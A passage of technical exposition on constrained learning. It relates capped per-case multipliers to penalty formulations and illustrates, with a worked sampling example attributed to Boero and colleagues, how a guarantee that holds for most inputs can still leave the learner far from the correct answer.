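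Multipliers for single cases can become very large when a rare input strongly affects the solution, so Boero and colleagues cap them. They prove that the capped problem corresponds to one that allows violations but adds a penalty equal to the cap for each unit of violation. For a rule about pairs, this is the plain pair penalty with λ equal to the cap. The pair penalty and the multiplier are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, at least for convex problems, where the two formulations have the same solution.

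Even a pointwise guarantee covers only "all but a small share" of inputs, and an example from Boero and colleagues shows how much the rest can matter. A learner must choose the largest number that does not exceed any input, and inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, because inputs can come arbitrarily close to it, but a learner that sees only samples will choose the smallest sample. If all inputs are equally likely, 100 samples bring the choice down to about 0.01. But if the chance of an input below x is e^(1 − 1/x), inputs near 0 are extremely rare. Getting down to 0.1 then takes about 8,000 samples, and getting down to 0.05 takes about 180 million. With 8,000 samples, the learner's choice breaks the rule for only about one new input in 8,000, but it is still far from the correct answer, at about 0.1 instead of 0.
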